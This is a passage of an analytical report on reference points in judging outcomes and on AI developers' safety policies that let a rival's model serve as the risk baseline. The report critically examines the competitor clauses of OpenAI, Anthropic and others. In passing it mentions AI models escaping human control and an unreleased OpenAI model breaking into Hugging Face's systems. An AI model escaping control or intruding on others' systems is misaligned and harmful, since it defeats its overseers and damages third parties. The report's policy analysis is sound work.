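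This suggests that people use several references at once, but it isn't strong evidence that they blend them into one. Carter and McBride assumed a single reference point and estimated what went into it. They also found only mixed evidence of loss aversion, and without loss aversion, people who blend their references would behave almost the same as people who use them separately.

### Winners who seem worse off than losers

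People usually rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if the result was due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied this tendency in five experiments on medical decisions and gambles. Boles and Messick (1995), in *A reverse outcome bias*, found conditions in which the tendency reverses.

In two experiments, people judged gamblers who had either won less or lost less than they could have. Participants rated some of the winners as less satisfied and more regretful than the losers. They also thought these winners had made a worse decision, although the losers had made the same choice.

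Suppose one gambler wins $20 but would have won $50 with a different bet, while another loses $20 but would have lost $50. If losses count double, the winner's result is worth 20 − 60 = −40 and the loser's is worth −40 + 30 = −10. The earlier proof that a better result always has a higher value still holds, because it requires both results to have the same references, and these gamblers have different alternatives.

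Boles and Messick found that people were more likely to compare their result with an alternative when it was certain that another choice would have led to it, and when another person had received it. A published table of scores meets both conditions, since the rival's 78 is a known result and the rival's customers already have that model. A developer whose model improved by 10 points but still trails might therefore get worse reviews than one whose model got slightly worse but still leads.

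### Minimum requirements and goals

A salary can also be above or below what a person needs to live on, or what they hope to earn. Tri-reference point theory holds that people judge outcomes by a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal, and that the minimum matters most. *The Influence of the Tri-reference Points on Fairness and Satisfaction Perception* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2018) tested how these three reference points interact with a comparison to someone else.

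Sixty students in the Chinese city of Hangzhou first answered questions about the salary for their first job. On average, they needed at least 2,800 yuan a month, expected 4,600 and hoped for 6,500. Other students then imagined receiving offers of 2,200, 3,700, 5,100 or 7,400 yuan, with one of the three figures between each offer and the next. Each offer came with the salary of a similar graduate, which was either the same or 200 to 400 yuan higher or lower. Participants rated their satisfaction and the fairness of the offer from 1 to 7.

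The first experiment, with 32 students, didn't mention the minimum, the expected salary or the goal. The second, with 30, and the third, with 59, stated them at the start. The average satisfaction ratings in the third experiment were:

| Monthly offer | Paid more than the other graduate | Paid the same | Paid less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 yuan (below the minimum) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| 3,700 yuan (below the expected salary) | 3.29 | 3.20 | 3.04 |
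| 5,100 yuan (above the expected salary) | 4.87 | 4.83 | 4.59 |
| 7,400 yuan (above the goal) | 6.29 | 6.31 | 5.92 |

When a graduate's salary was below the minimum, the other graduate's salary made no significant difference to satisfaction. When it was above the goal, being paid less than the other graduate lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points, but being paid more did not raise it. If people judge AI models in the same way, a hospital that needs a score of 80 would be equally unhappy with a model that scores 70 whether the best rival scored 65 or 78. The rival's score would matter more to a customer who finds both models good enough.

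For each yuan, the comparison with the other graduate mattered about twice as much as the salary itself. At equal pay, going from 5,100 to 7,400 yuan raised satisfaction by 1.48 points, or 0.06 per 100 yuan. At the top salary, falling behind the other graduate lowered it by 0.13 per 100 yuan. Other people's pay may seem to hardly matter in the table partly because of the amounts Zhao and colleagues chose. The gap between the two graduates averaged about 300 yuan, while the offers were 1,400 to 2,300 yuan apart.

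A simpler explanation for most of the results is that people like to earn more. Every salary above the goal was also higher than every salary below it, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of passing the goal from that of the extra money. Zhao and colleagues reply that the other graduate's salary mattered to different degrees at different pay levels only in the two experiments that stated the references. But the first experiment was small, so its lack of a significant interaction doesn't show that there wasn't one. A better test would keep the salary the same and change the stated minimum or goal.

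### How one failure affects the rest

Adding up gains and losses assumes that a failure doesn't change how people feel about a success. Weingarten, Bhatia and Mellers (2019), in *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, tested this assumption in four studies of people with an academic goal and a fitness goal. People were loss averse about each goal on its own, but reaching one and missing the other felt worse than the sum of the pleasure and the pain.

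In two studies by Weingarten and colleagues, a mixed result felt closer to two failures than to two successes. They compared a model that simply adds people's feelings about the two outcomes with one in which a single failure can drag down the overall feeling. The second model fit better in both studies, even on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It scored 348 against 430 in one study and 334 against 380 in the other, where lower is better.

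The pattern was less clear for individuals. The model with the drag fitted significantly better than simple addition for 43% of participants in one study and 48% in the other. Each participant in the first of these studies gave only 49 ratings, so the researchers may have missed the effect in some of those who didn't show it. Very few people showed the opposite pattern, in which one success raises the overall judgment.

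Ignoring the drag also makes people look more loss averse than they are. Under simple addition, people in the same two studies appeared to weigh a shortfall 5.7 and 5.5 times as heavily as a gain. With the drag included, the figures fell to 3.5 and 3.7.

Another version that fitted almost as well subtracts part of the difference between the two feelings:

overall feeling = *v*₁ + *v*₂ − *k* × |*v*₁ − *v*₂|.

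Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of the two comparisons, and *k* was 0.27 in one study and 0.22 in the other. In the example with AI models, the values are +10 and −16, which add up to −6. They are 26 apart, so with *k* = 0.27 the conflict subtracts another 7 points, for a total of −13.

This makes the new model look worse, but still better than the old one. The old model's values are 0 and −36, so its total is −36 − 0.27 × 36 = −45.7. The improvement is now worth about 33 points instead of 30. As long as *k* is below 1, a higher score always gives a higher total, because the penalty cannot fully cancel an increase in either value.

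The studies concerned two goals in different areas of life, whereas the example compares one score with two references. The studies more closely resemble the case of a model that meets expectations on coding but not on writing. A reviewer who reacts like these participants would rate such a model lower than one would expect from its separate results.

### Which reference people choose

When people have to choose for themselves, they may not use every available reference. Baillon and colleagues ran a high-stakes experiment with 139 students and employees of a university in Moldova. Each participant made 70 choices between gambles and had a one-in-three chance of playing one of them for real money. Those who played won, on average, more than half the average weekly wage.

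The researchers tested six rules for setting a reference point. Suppose one gamble pays 100 or nothing with equal chances, and another pays 75 a quarter of the time and 25 otherwise. A cautious person might use 25 as the reference, because the second gamble guarantees at least that much. A more optimistic person might use 75, the lower of the two gambles' best prizes.

About 30% of participants compared gambles with what they already had, and about another 30% with the best amount they could be sure of. About 20% compared each gamble with its own possible results, and about 10% used the optimistic rule. The optimists weighed gains about twice as heavily as losses, while participants overall weighed losses 2.34 times as heavily as gains. For 32 of the 139 participants, no single rule was at least 50% likely to be the one they used.

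None of the six rules involved another person's result, so the experiment can't show how many people would have used a rival.

### Comparison points as information

A reader may think less of a score of 70 after seeing a rival's 78 without feeling any loss. Few people know whether 70 is a good score on a particular test, and the 78 shows that a better one is possible. Graeber and Enke (2026) argue in *Comparisons* that people often use comparison points this way, as clues when they are unsure what to decide.

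Suppose you are offered $20 an hour but aren't sure how many hours you want to work. A friend with similar tastes works 6 hours at $30 an hour, which is 0.2 hours for each dollar of hourly pay. If you apply the same ratio to your $20 wage, you will work 4 hours. Had your friend worked 6 hours at only $20, you would work 6. You therefore work less if your friend earns a higher wage for the same hours, and more if your friend works longer hours at the same wage.

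Graeber and Enke call the friend's wage an input comparator, because you take your own wage as given, and the friend's hours an output comparator, because you are deciding your own hours. They predict that decisions move away from input comparators and towards output comparators.

In one experiment, participants named the lowest payment they would accept for a certain number of tasks. They also saw how many tasks another participant had been offered and what payment that person had asked for. Participants asked for more money when the other person had asked for more, but for less when the other person had been offered more tasks.

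The same thing happened with a question that has a correct answer. Participants saw another person's answer to a similar problem, then used a test result to estimate the chance that a patient was ill. The other person's problem and answer affected these estimates, and envy and loss aversion can't plausibly explain why.

Graeber and Enke also reviewed 102 earlier papers that they could classify, and 101 had results in the direction they predicted, though deciding what counts as an input or an output is partly subjective. The pattern wasn't obvious to experts. When 105 social scientists tried to predict the results of four experiments, an average of only 20% got the direction right for input comparators, which is worse than random guessing.

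When a buyer compares a new AI model with a rival, the rival's score is an input comparator and the rival's price is an output comparator. Suppose the rival scores 78 and costs $20 a month, and the new model scores 70. A buyer who thinks price should be proportional to score would pay about $18 a month for the new model. If the rival scored 90 at the same price, the buyer would pay less than $16. If the rival scored 78 but cost $40, the buyer would pay about $36. The new model therefore seems worth less when the rival scores higher and worth more when the rival is more expensive.

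Loss aversion and the information account both predict that a rival's 78 will lower people's opinion of a model that scores 70. An experiment could distinguish between them by telling only some readers what the scores mean, for example that a model needs 65 to do a certain job without help. The rival's score should matter less to those readers than to the others if it mainly serves as information, but about as much if people simply dislike being behind.

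In their payment experiment, Graeber and Enke similarly asked some participants to name a price for a wide range of workloads before the real decision, so that they would think about what the work was worth to them. This reduced the effect of the comparison points by more than 40%. Telling participants that the comparison points were random and meaningless also reduced the effect substantially, but didn't remove it.

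Another test is to compare a rival 8 points above the new model with one 8 points below it. Loss aversion predicts that the higher-scoring rival will lower the new model's rating by more than the lower-scoring rival will raise it. The information account, in its basic form, predicts no difference in size. Ordóñez and colleagues found an asymmetry in satisfaction, which by this test favours loss aversion. Both explanations can be right, and Graeber and Enke accept that people may also care about comparisons for their own sake.

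People also rely more on comparisons when they have little other information. *The inconsistent role of comparison others and procedural justice* reports that participants cared more about how a salary compared with other people's when they evaluated one job offer than when they evaluated several and could compare the offers directly. Likewise, someone reading a single system card may depend more heavily on the reference models the developer chose than a buyer who is trying out three models does.

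### Firms that improve but trail their competitors

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers look for changes when performance falls below an acceptable level, which later researchers call the aspiration level. A historical aspiration is based on the firm's own past results and corresponds to the predecessor, while a social aspiration is based on competitors' results and corresponds to the rival.

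The theory predicts that a firm that falls below its aspirations will search for solutions, for instance by spending more on research and development. In 2003, Greve found evidence of this among Japanese shipbuilders. But the prediction is unclear for a firm that has improved on its past performance and still trails its competitors.

Lucas, Knoben and Meeus, in *Contradictory Yet Coherent*, compare three rules that managers might follow:

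- Under the fire-alarm rule, they respond to whichever comparison is bad, so the firm spends more on research.
- Under the self-enhancing rule, they concentrate on whichever comparison is good, so the firm spends less.
- Under the affordance-urgency rule, which Lucas and colleagues propose, they consider both. A firm that is improving but behind has a reason to invest and the means to do so, so it spends more. A firm that is ahead but getting worse spends less.

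Earlier evidence was mixed. Baum and co-authors' 2005 study of how Canadian investment banks choose partners supported the fire-alarm rule, but Greve's 1998 study of American radio stations found no significant effect when the two comparisons disagreed.

There is some evidence that individuals choose flattering reference points. Johnson, Ilies and Boles, in *Alternative reference points and outcome evaluation*, measured people's mood before and after a task. Participants in a bad mood felt better afterwards only if they had another reference point that made their result look good. After a disappointing year, a manager might have a similar motive to compare the firm's results with the previous year's instead of with competitors'.

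Lucas and colleagues tested the rules on 1,750 firms that spend heavily on research, from many countries and industries. They compared each firm's sales growth in 2008 with its own growth in 2007 and with the average growth of other firms in its industry. They then measured how its R&D intensity (research spending as a share of sales) changed between 2008 and 2009.

| | Growth above competitors' | Growth below competitors' |
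|---|---|---|
| Growth above the firm's own past | No significant change | R&D intensity fell |
| Growth below the firm's own past | No significant change | R&D intensity rose |

So firms that were ahead of their own past but behind their competitors, like the new model in the example, reduced the share of sales they spent on research. This fits the self-enhancing rule and contradicts the other two. But none of the three rules explains all the results, because the self-enhancing rule also predicts a reduction for firms that were ahead of their competitors but behind their own past, and those firms showed no significant change.

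The size of the effect is uncertain. In the fitted results, R&D spending as a share of sales rose by up to 11 percentage points for firms that were behind on both comparisons and fell by up to 70 points for firms that were improving but trailing. A 70-point fall is possible only for a firm that was spending at least 70% of its sales on R&D.

R&D intensity can also fall without a cut in research. If a firm raises its research budget from 10 million to 11 million while its sales grow from 100 million to 121 million, its intensity falls from 10% to about 9%. Intensity rises if sales shrink and the budget stays the same. Many firms lost sales in the recession, so a study of 2008 and 2009 is hard to interpret.

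Lv, Chen and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with data on publicly listed firms. R&D intensity fell when the historical and social comparisons were inconsistent and rose when they were consistent. The researchers suggest that managers hold back from searching for solutions when feedback is inconsistent.

A firm's response may also depend on which goal matters most to it. Keil et al. (2023), in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, note earlier findings that an organisation may not search harder after failing at its main goal if it did well on a secondary one. An AI developer that misses its coding target might react less strongly if the same model did well at mathematics.

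### Risk taking and new products

Performance relative to competitors and performance relative to one's own past can have opposite effects on risk taking. Lucas and colleagues describe earlier research finding that American manufacturers that were performing well took more risks the further they were above their own past results, but fewer the further they were above similar firms.

*Double Reference Points* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2015) studied the same combination in individuals. Participants who were aware of both references avoided risk when they had gained money, whether they were ahead of or behind other people. When they had lost money, they took risks if they were ahead and avoided them if they were behind. So people who had gained but trailed others, like the improving developer, tended to avoid risk. This fits the fall in R&D intensity at such firms only if managers see research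 as a gamble. Lucas and colleagues argue that research is as much a way to avoid the longer-term risk of falling behind.

Joseph and Gaba (2015), in *The fog of feedback*, found a different pattern in product launches. Firms introduced more new products when the historical and social comparisons were correlated over time, either positively (consistent feedback) or negatively (inconsistent feedback), and fewer when the two were only weakly correlated (ambiguous feedback).

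This seems to conflict with the studies of research spending because Joseph and Gaba use "inconsistent" in a different sense. Suppose a developer's last four models beat their predecessors by 4, 6, 8 and 10 points and trailed the best rival by 8, 6, 4 and 2. Lucas and colleagues would call the feedback inconsistent at every release, because one comparison is positive and the other negative, while Joseph and Gaba would call it consistent, because both comparisons improve together. If the developer had instead trailed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, Joseph and Gaba would call the feedback inconsistent, but the developer's managers could still see clearly that it was improving more slowly than the best rival.

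By this measure, managers struggle most when the two comparisons have no stable relationship. In a short article also called *The Fog of Feedback*, Joseph says that when signals are unclear, managers typically look at the most favourable ones. He adds that ambiguity can prolong arguments over what to do, as at the phone maker BlackBerry, where it delayed product launches.

The video game publishers studied by Parker et al. are perhaps the firms in this research most like AI developers, because their performance was measured by the quality of each product. *Ready, Set, Slow* analysed 1,332 games released by 48 publishers between 2006 and 2009. The researchers predicted that a publisher would slow down its later releases if a game was better or worse than the publisher's own reputation and its competitors' had led people to expect. The publisher needs time to find out what went wrong after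 a bad game, or what went right after an unusually good one. The results largely matched these predictions, though the researchers also expected strong sales to weaken the effect. An AI developer whose model beats its predecessor but trails a rival would have both reasons to wait, unless competition forces it to release the next model anyway.

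## Using a rival's model as the baseline for a release decision

A developer deciding whether its new model is safe enough to release may ask how much risk the model adds, and the answer depends on which model it is compared with. A gain in hacking ability over the developer's own last model looks like a new danger, but it may not count as one if a rival already offers a model that hacks better. Several developers have written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies, and some of them could use such a comparison to justify weaker safeguards.

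### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, while marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack next year is 5.0% without the new model and 5.1% with it. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points and the absolute risk is 5.1%. A developer whose rule is to add no more than half a percentage point would release the model, but one whose rule is to release nothing while the total is above 1% would hold it back. These decisions would be reversed for a model that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.9%, because the total stays below 1% but the increase is more than half a point.

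Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally sensible to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can estimate their absolute probability well, but a comparison can be informative even when the absolute risks are uncertain. Other industries use marginal risk too. Under the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

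A competitor's product is a much stranger baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people. The closest precedent they mention is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

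In the hacking test example, the new model scored 70 and the rival's scored 78, so releasing the new model gives criminals nothing new as long as they can use the rival's. If the rival withdrew its model the next day, the new model would be the best tool available, 10 points better than its predecessor. Only a downloadable model is a dependable baseline in this respect, because its developer can't take back the copies.

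Scores also leave out safeguards. Suppose the developer's safeguards would limit criminals to 30 points' worth of help from the new model, and the rival's safeguards limit them to 40. Criminals can then reach 40 by using the rival's model. If the developer dropped its safeguards, they could reach 70 with the new model, even though the rival's model scores higher on hacking. If anyone could download the rival's model and strip out its safeguards, criminals would already have 78, and dropping the safeguards on the new model would add nothing by this measure.

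### The argument for weaker safeguards, and its weak points

A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival has to argue roughly as follows:

- The rival's model is at least as capable of helping with the harm in question.
- The rival's safeguards are weaker.
- The amount of harm depends only on the best tool that people can get.
- Therefore, relaxing the developer's own safeguards would add little harm.

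The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but the developer would need to be confident that all of them are. If it is 80% sure of each, and the three judgements are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Judging a rival's capability is difficult because developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, but it applied them as a precaution. Under a competitor clause, overestimating a rival's model instead gives a developer a reason to relax its own protections.

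Williams and colleagues point out that public claims about a model are a poor guide to what it can do, because companies may exaggerate or use tests that can't be compared. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind American models than DeepSeek's own report did, so a competitor that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated what criminals could already do with the model.

Checking more rivals makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose a developer checks ten rival models, none of which is dangerous, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that one is. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and one false alarm could be enough to justify weaker safeguards.

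Independent testing helps with this problem, and so does having companies test each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried. The premise may also become true more often. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicts that the most advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long.

A rival's safeguards are harder to assess than its capability. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who only observes a model's behavior may miss measures that the company applied before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence of weaker protection. Williams and colleagues write that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work. Safeguards are again easier to assess for a downloadable model, because its users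 can remove many of them.

The premise that criminals will use the best available tool holds only if they know about it and can switch to it. Some may not know that the rival's model can help them, especially if nobody has published its dangerous abilities. Others may find it hard to switch, perhaps because a downloadable model needs expensive computers and some technical skill. If 40 out of 100 would-be attackers use only the developer's well-known model, relaxing its safeguards helps those 40 even when a better tool exists. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but not all.

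They think a second dangerous model probably adds something for someone who already has the first. Models have different strengths, so a criminal can use one for the steps at which the other fails. In the earlier example, the weaker of two models solved five tasks that the stronger one couldn't. If those are hacking tasks, a criminal who already has the stronger model gains all five by adding the weaker one.

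The premise also fails for accidents, for the simpler reason that a rival's worse record does not protect the developer's own users. Suppose two developers each handle 100 million conversations a week. The rival's model gives seriously harmful medical advice in 5 of every million conversations, and the developer's model does so in 1. Together they cause 600 cases a week. If the developer relaxes its safeguards to match the rival, the total rises to 1,000.

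The same goes for AI systems that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second model with the same independent chance raises the chance of at least one escape to 1.99%, so it adds almost as much risk as the first. They also worry that several escaped models could make one another more dangerous.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its safety policy in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of new ways. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. Before doing so, it must "rigorously confirm"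 that this has happened, and it must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

These conditions answer some of the objections. Requiring rigorous confirmation of the facts should rule out decisions based on a rival's press release, and public acknowledgement lets outsiders challenge the decision. But OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase, and it would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

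Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards those companies are known to use. The framework requires OpenAI to publicly acknowledge an adjustment to the required safeguards, so a rival's model could change the outcome of an ordinary decision without triggering that requirement.

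OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet the requirements of Californian and European law, appears to set an absolute limit on risk. Under this policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. How much this constrains OpenAI depends on how much risk the company considers acceptable.

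### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government. In October 2024 it broadened the exception. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a small amount of risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

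Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force from July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to work on safety while the others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

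Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts with a lower level and rises above it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its future models, but now recommends this to the industry instead. Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had, but it dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable.

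Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates an obligation. Two concern "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
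|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
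| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

All three commitments push Anthropic towards more safety, which makes the appendix quite different from the old exception. But the table has no row for a close competitor with poor safeguards, which is the situation the collective action argument is about. The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all competitors can show that their models are safe, so it no longer applies if four can and a fifth can't. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

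In that situation, Anthropic promises mostly disclosure. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report as well as the chief executive.

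These provisions may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

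Anthropic might find it hard to show that it has the clear lead described in the appendix. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index in November, although the index doesn't measure how well a model automates research. If OpenAI is close behind, Anthropic's obligation to delay would depend on strong evidence about the safety of OpenAI and every other close competitor.

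### Other developers

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied comparisons with competitors in at least six of the 13 safety policies that AI organisations had published by October 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its recommended level of security against theft if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company had already removed a broader sentence from the February 2025 version, which said that its adoption of the policy's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

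Under its February 2025 policy, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including downloadable models. Under its policy from the same month, Amazon compares the help a model gives with weapons or hacking to the help available from public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

Meta's February 2025 policy went furthest by building the comparison into its definition of the "critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two developers applied this rule literally and released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could conclude that its own model was not critical, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

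Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every owner liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it because of a competitor might have a particularly weak defense, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

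### What developers have done in practice

The clearest recent test of OpenAI's policy led to tighter safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Another of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and required stronger safeguards for the release, according to its *Path to Astra*.

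The episode also shows why a developer might want to use a competitor clause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and a rival without such monitoring would not need that extra computing power. The clause could change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August.

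A developer that can show that absolute risk is low does not need to compare itself with competitors. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers fall behind careless ones, "has not yet arisen". The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in absolute terms, for instance that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold.

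Moonshot cut the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro because of a comparison with rivals' models. The objections about combined tools and extra users apply to that decision too, but the comparison was a reason to remove an ability, whereas a competitor clause gives a developer a reason to remove a safeguard.

### Whether restraint by one developer helps

Defenders of competitor clauses start from the fact that a developer controls only its own models. In the medical advice example, the careful developer causes 100 of the 600 weekly cases. If it withdrew its model and all its users moved to the rival, the total would rise to 1,000. Holding back would then make people less safe, as Anthropic fears.

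This is a good reason for the careful developer to stay in the market, but relaxing its safeguards to the rival's level would also produce 1,000 cases. Defending weaker safeguards requires the further assumption that strict ones drive users away. Suppose half of the developer's users would leave for the rival because its model refuses too many harmless requests. The total with strict safeguards would be 50 + 750 = 800 cases. If slightly looser safeguards kept those users, with a rate of 2 cases per million conversations, the total would be 200 + 500 = 700. A small relaxation could therefore reduce harm, as long as the developer stays well above the rival's standard and has good evidence that users would otherwise leave.

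Critics worry about what happens when every developer reasons this way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets the standard and the others lower theirs to avoid a disadvantage. They also fear that small increases in risk could add up unnoticed.

OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent such a race. If every developer followed it with perfect information, standards would stop falling just above those of the least careful developer, which could still be far below where they started.

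Standards could keep falling even if no developer starts out careless, because each has imperfect information about the other's safeguards. For example, two developers might both stand at 80 on a protection scale from 0 to 100. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 5 points, a bias that Williams and colleagues consider plausible. Each therefore believes the other is at 75 and moves to 76, thinking it is still the more protective. Each then believes the other is at 71 and moves to 72. After ten rounds both are at 40. Shared evidence about safeguards could stop this, so OpenAI's promise to publish such evidence matters as much as its promise to stay more protective than its rivals.

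Williams and Freund see another bad incentive in a promise to pause unless the developer's share of the risk is small, because it gives the developer a strong reason to argue that its share is small even when it isn't. They were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewritten policy, particularly for dropping the promise to pause, but came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

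### A small margin on a large total

A simple calculation shows how little marginal risk can reveal about the total. Suppose several developers are trying to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. The first one built determines what happens to the world, and it is 90% likely to be disastrous. With *n* developers, the chance of disaster is

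0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 96.0% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points to the risk, because the other two would carry on without it. These three contributions add up to less than 9 points out of a total of 89, so most of the danger isn't counted in any developer's marginal risk. If their methods are so similar that they would all succeed or all fail, the chance of disaster is 72% and each can claim to add nothing.

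The 2.9-point figure is the right one for a developer deciding alone, if its choice doesn't affect the others. For a government that could stop all three developers, or for the developers if they could agree among themselves, the relevant figure is 89. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Marginal analysis of a single release takes most of those choices as given.

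The result also depends on the risks being large enough to overlap. If three models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 2.97%. The third model adds 0.98 percentage points of that, nearly as much as the first. The claim that one more developer makes hardly any difference is therefore most convincing when a catastrophe is already almost certain.

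A new developer could also change the odds for the others. If a third competitor makes everyone hurry, so that the first superintelligence is 92% likely to be disastrous instead of 90%, its arrival adds 4.9 points rather than 2.9. If it is much more careful than the other two, and its own superintelligence would be only 50% likely to be disastrous, its arrival lowers the total. Each of the three is equally likely to be first, so the chance of disaster is

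0.992 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 76.1%,

which is 10.3 points lower than with two developers.

That is the best case for a safety-minded company that joins the race, and it still leaves about a three in four chance of disaster. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by committing the company to acknowledge when it believes its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the risks from other developers' models.

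## Baselines that stay fixed and baselines that move

Suppose a developer may release a new model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the previous one on a test of hacking. The current model scores 30. The developer releases ten more models, each scoring 4 points above the last. All ten pass, and the tenth scores 70, 40 points above the starting model. If the developer had measured every gain from the starting model instead, the first release would have passed at +4 and the second would have failed at +8.

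The first rule has a moving baseline, which the developer replaces as newer models come out. The second has a fixed baseline, which stays at one model or one date. The findings conflict even though every score is the same, because the small gains add up to the large one:

*s*₁₀ − *s*₀ = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + … + (*s*₁₀ − *s*₉) = 10 × 4 = 40.

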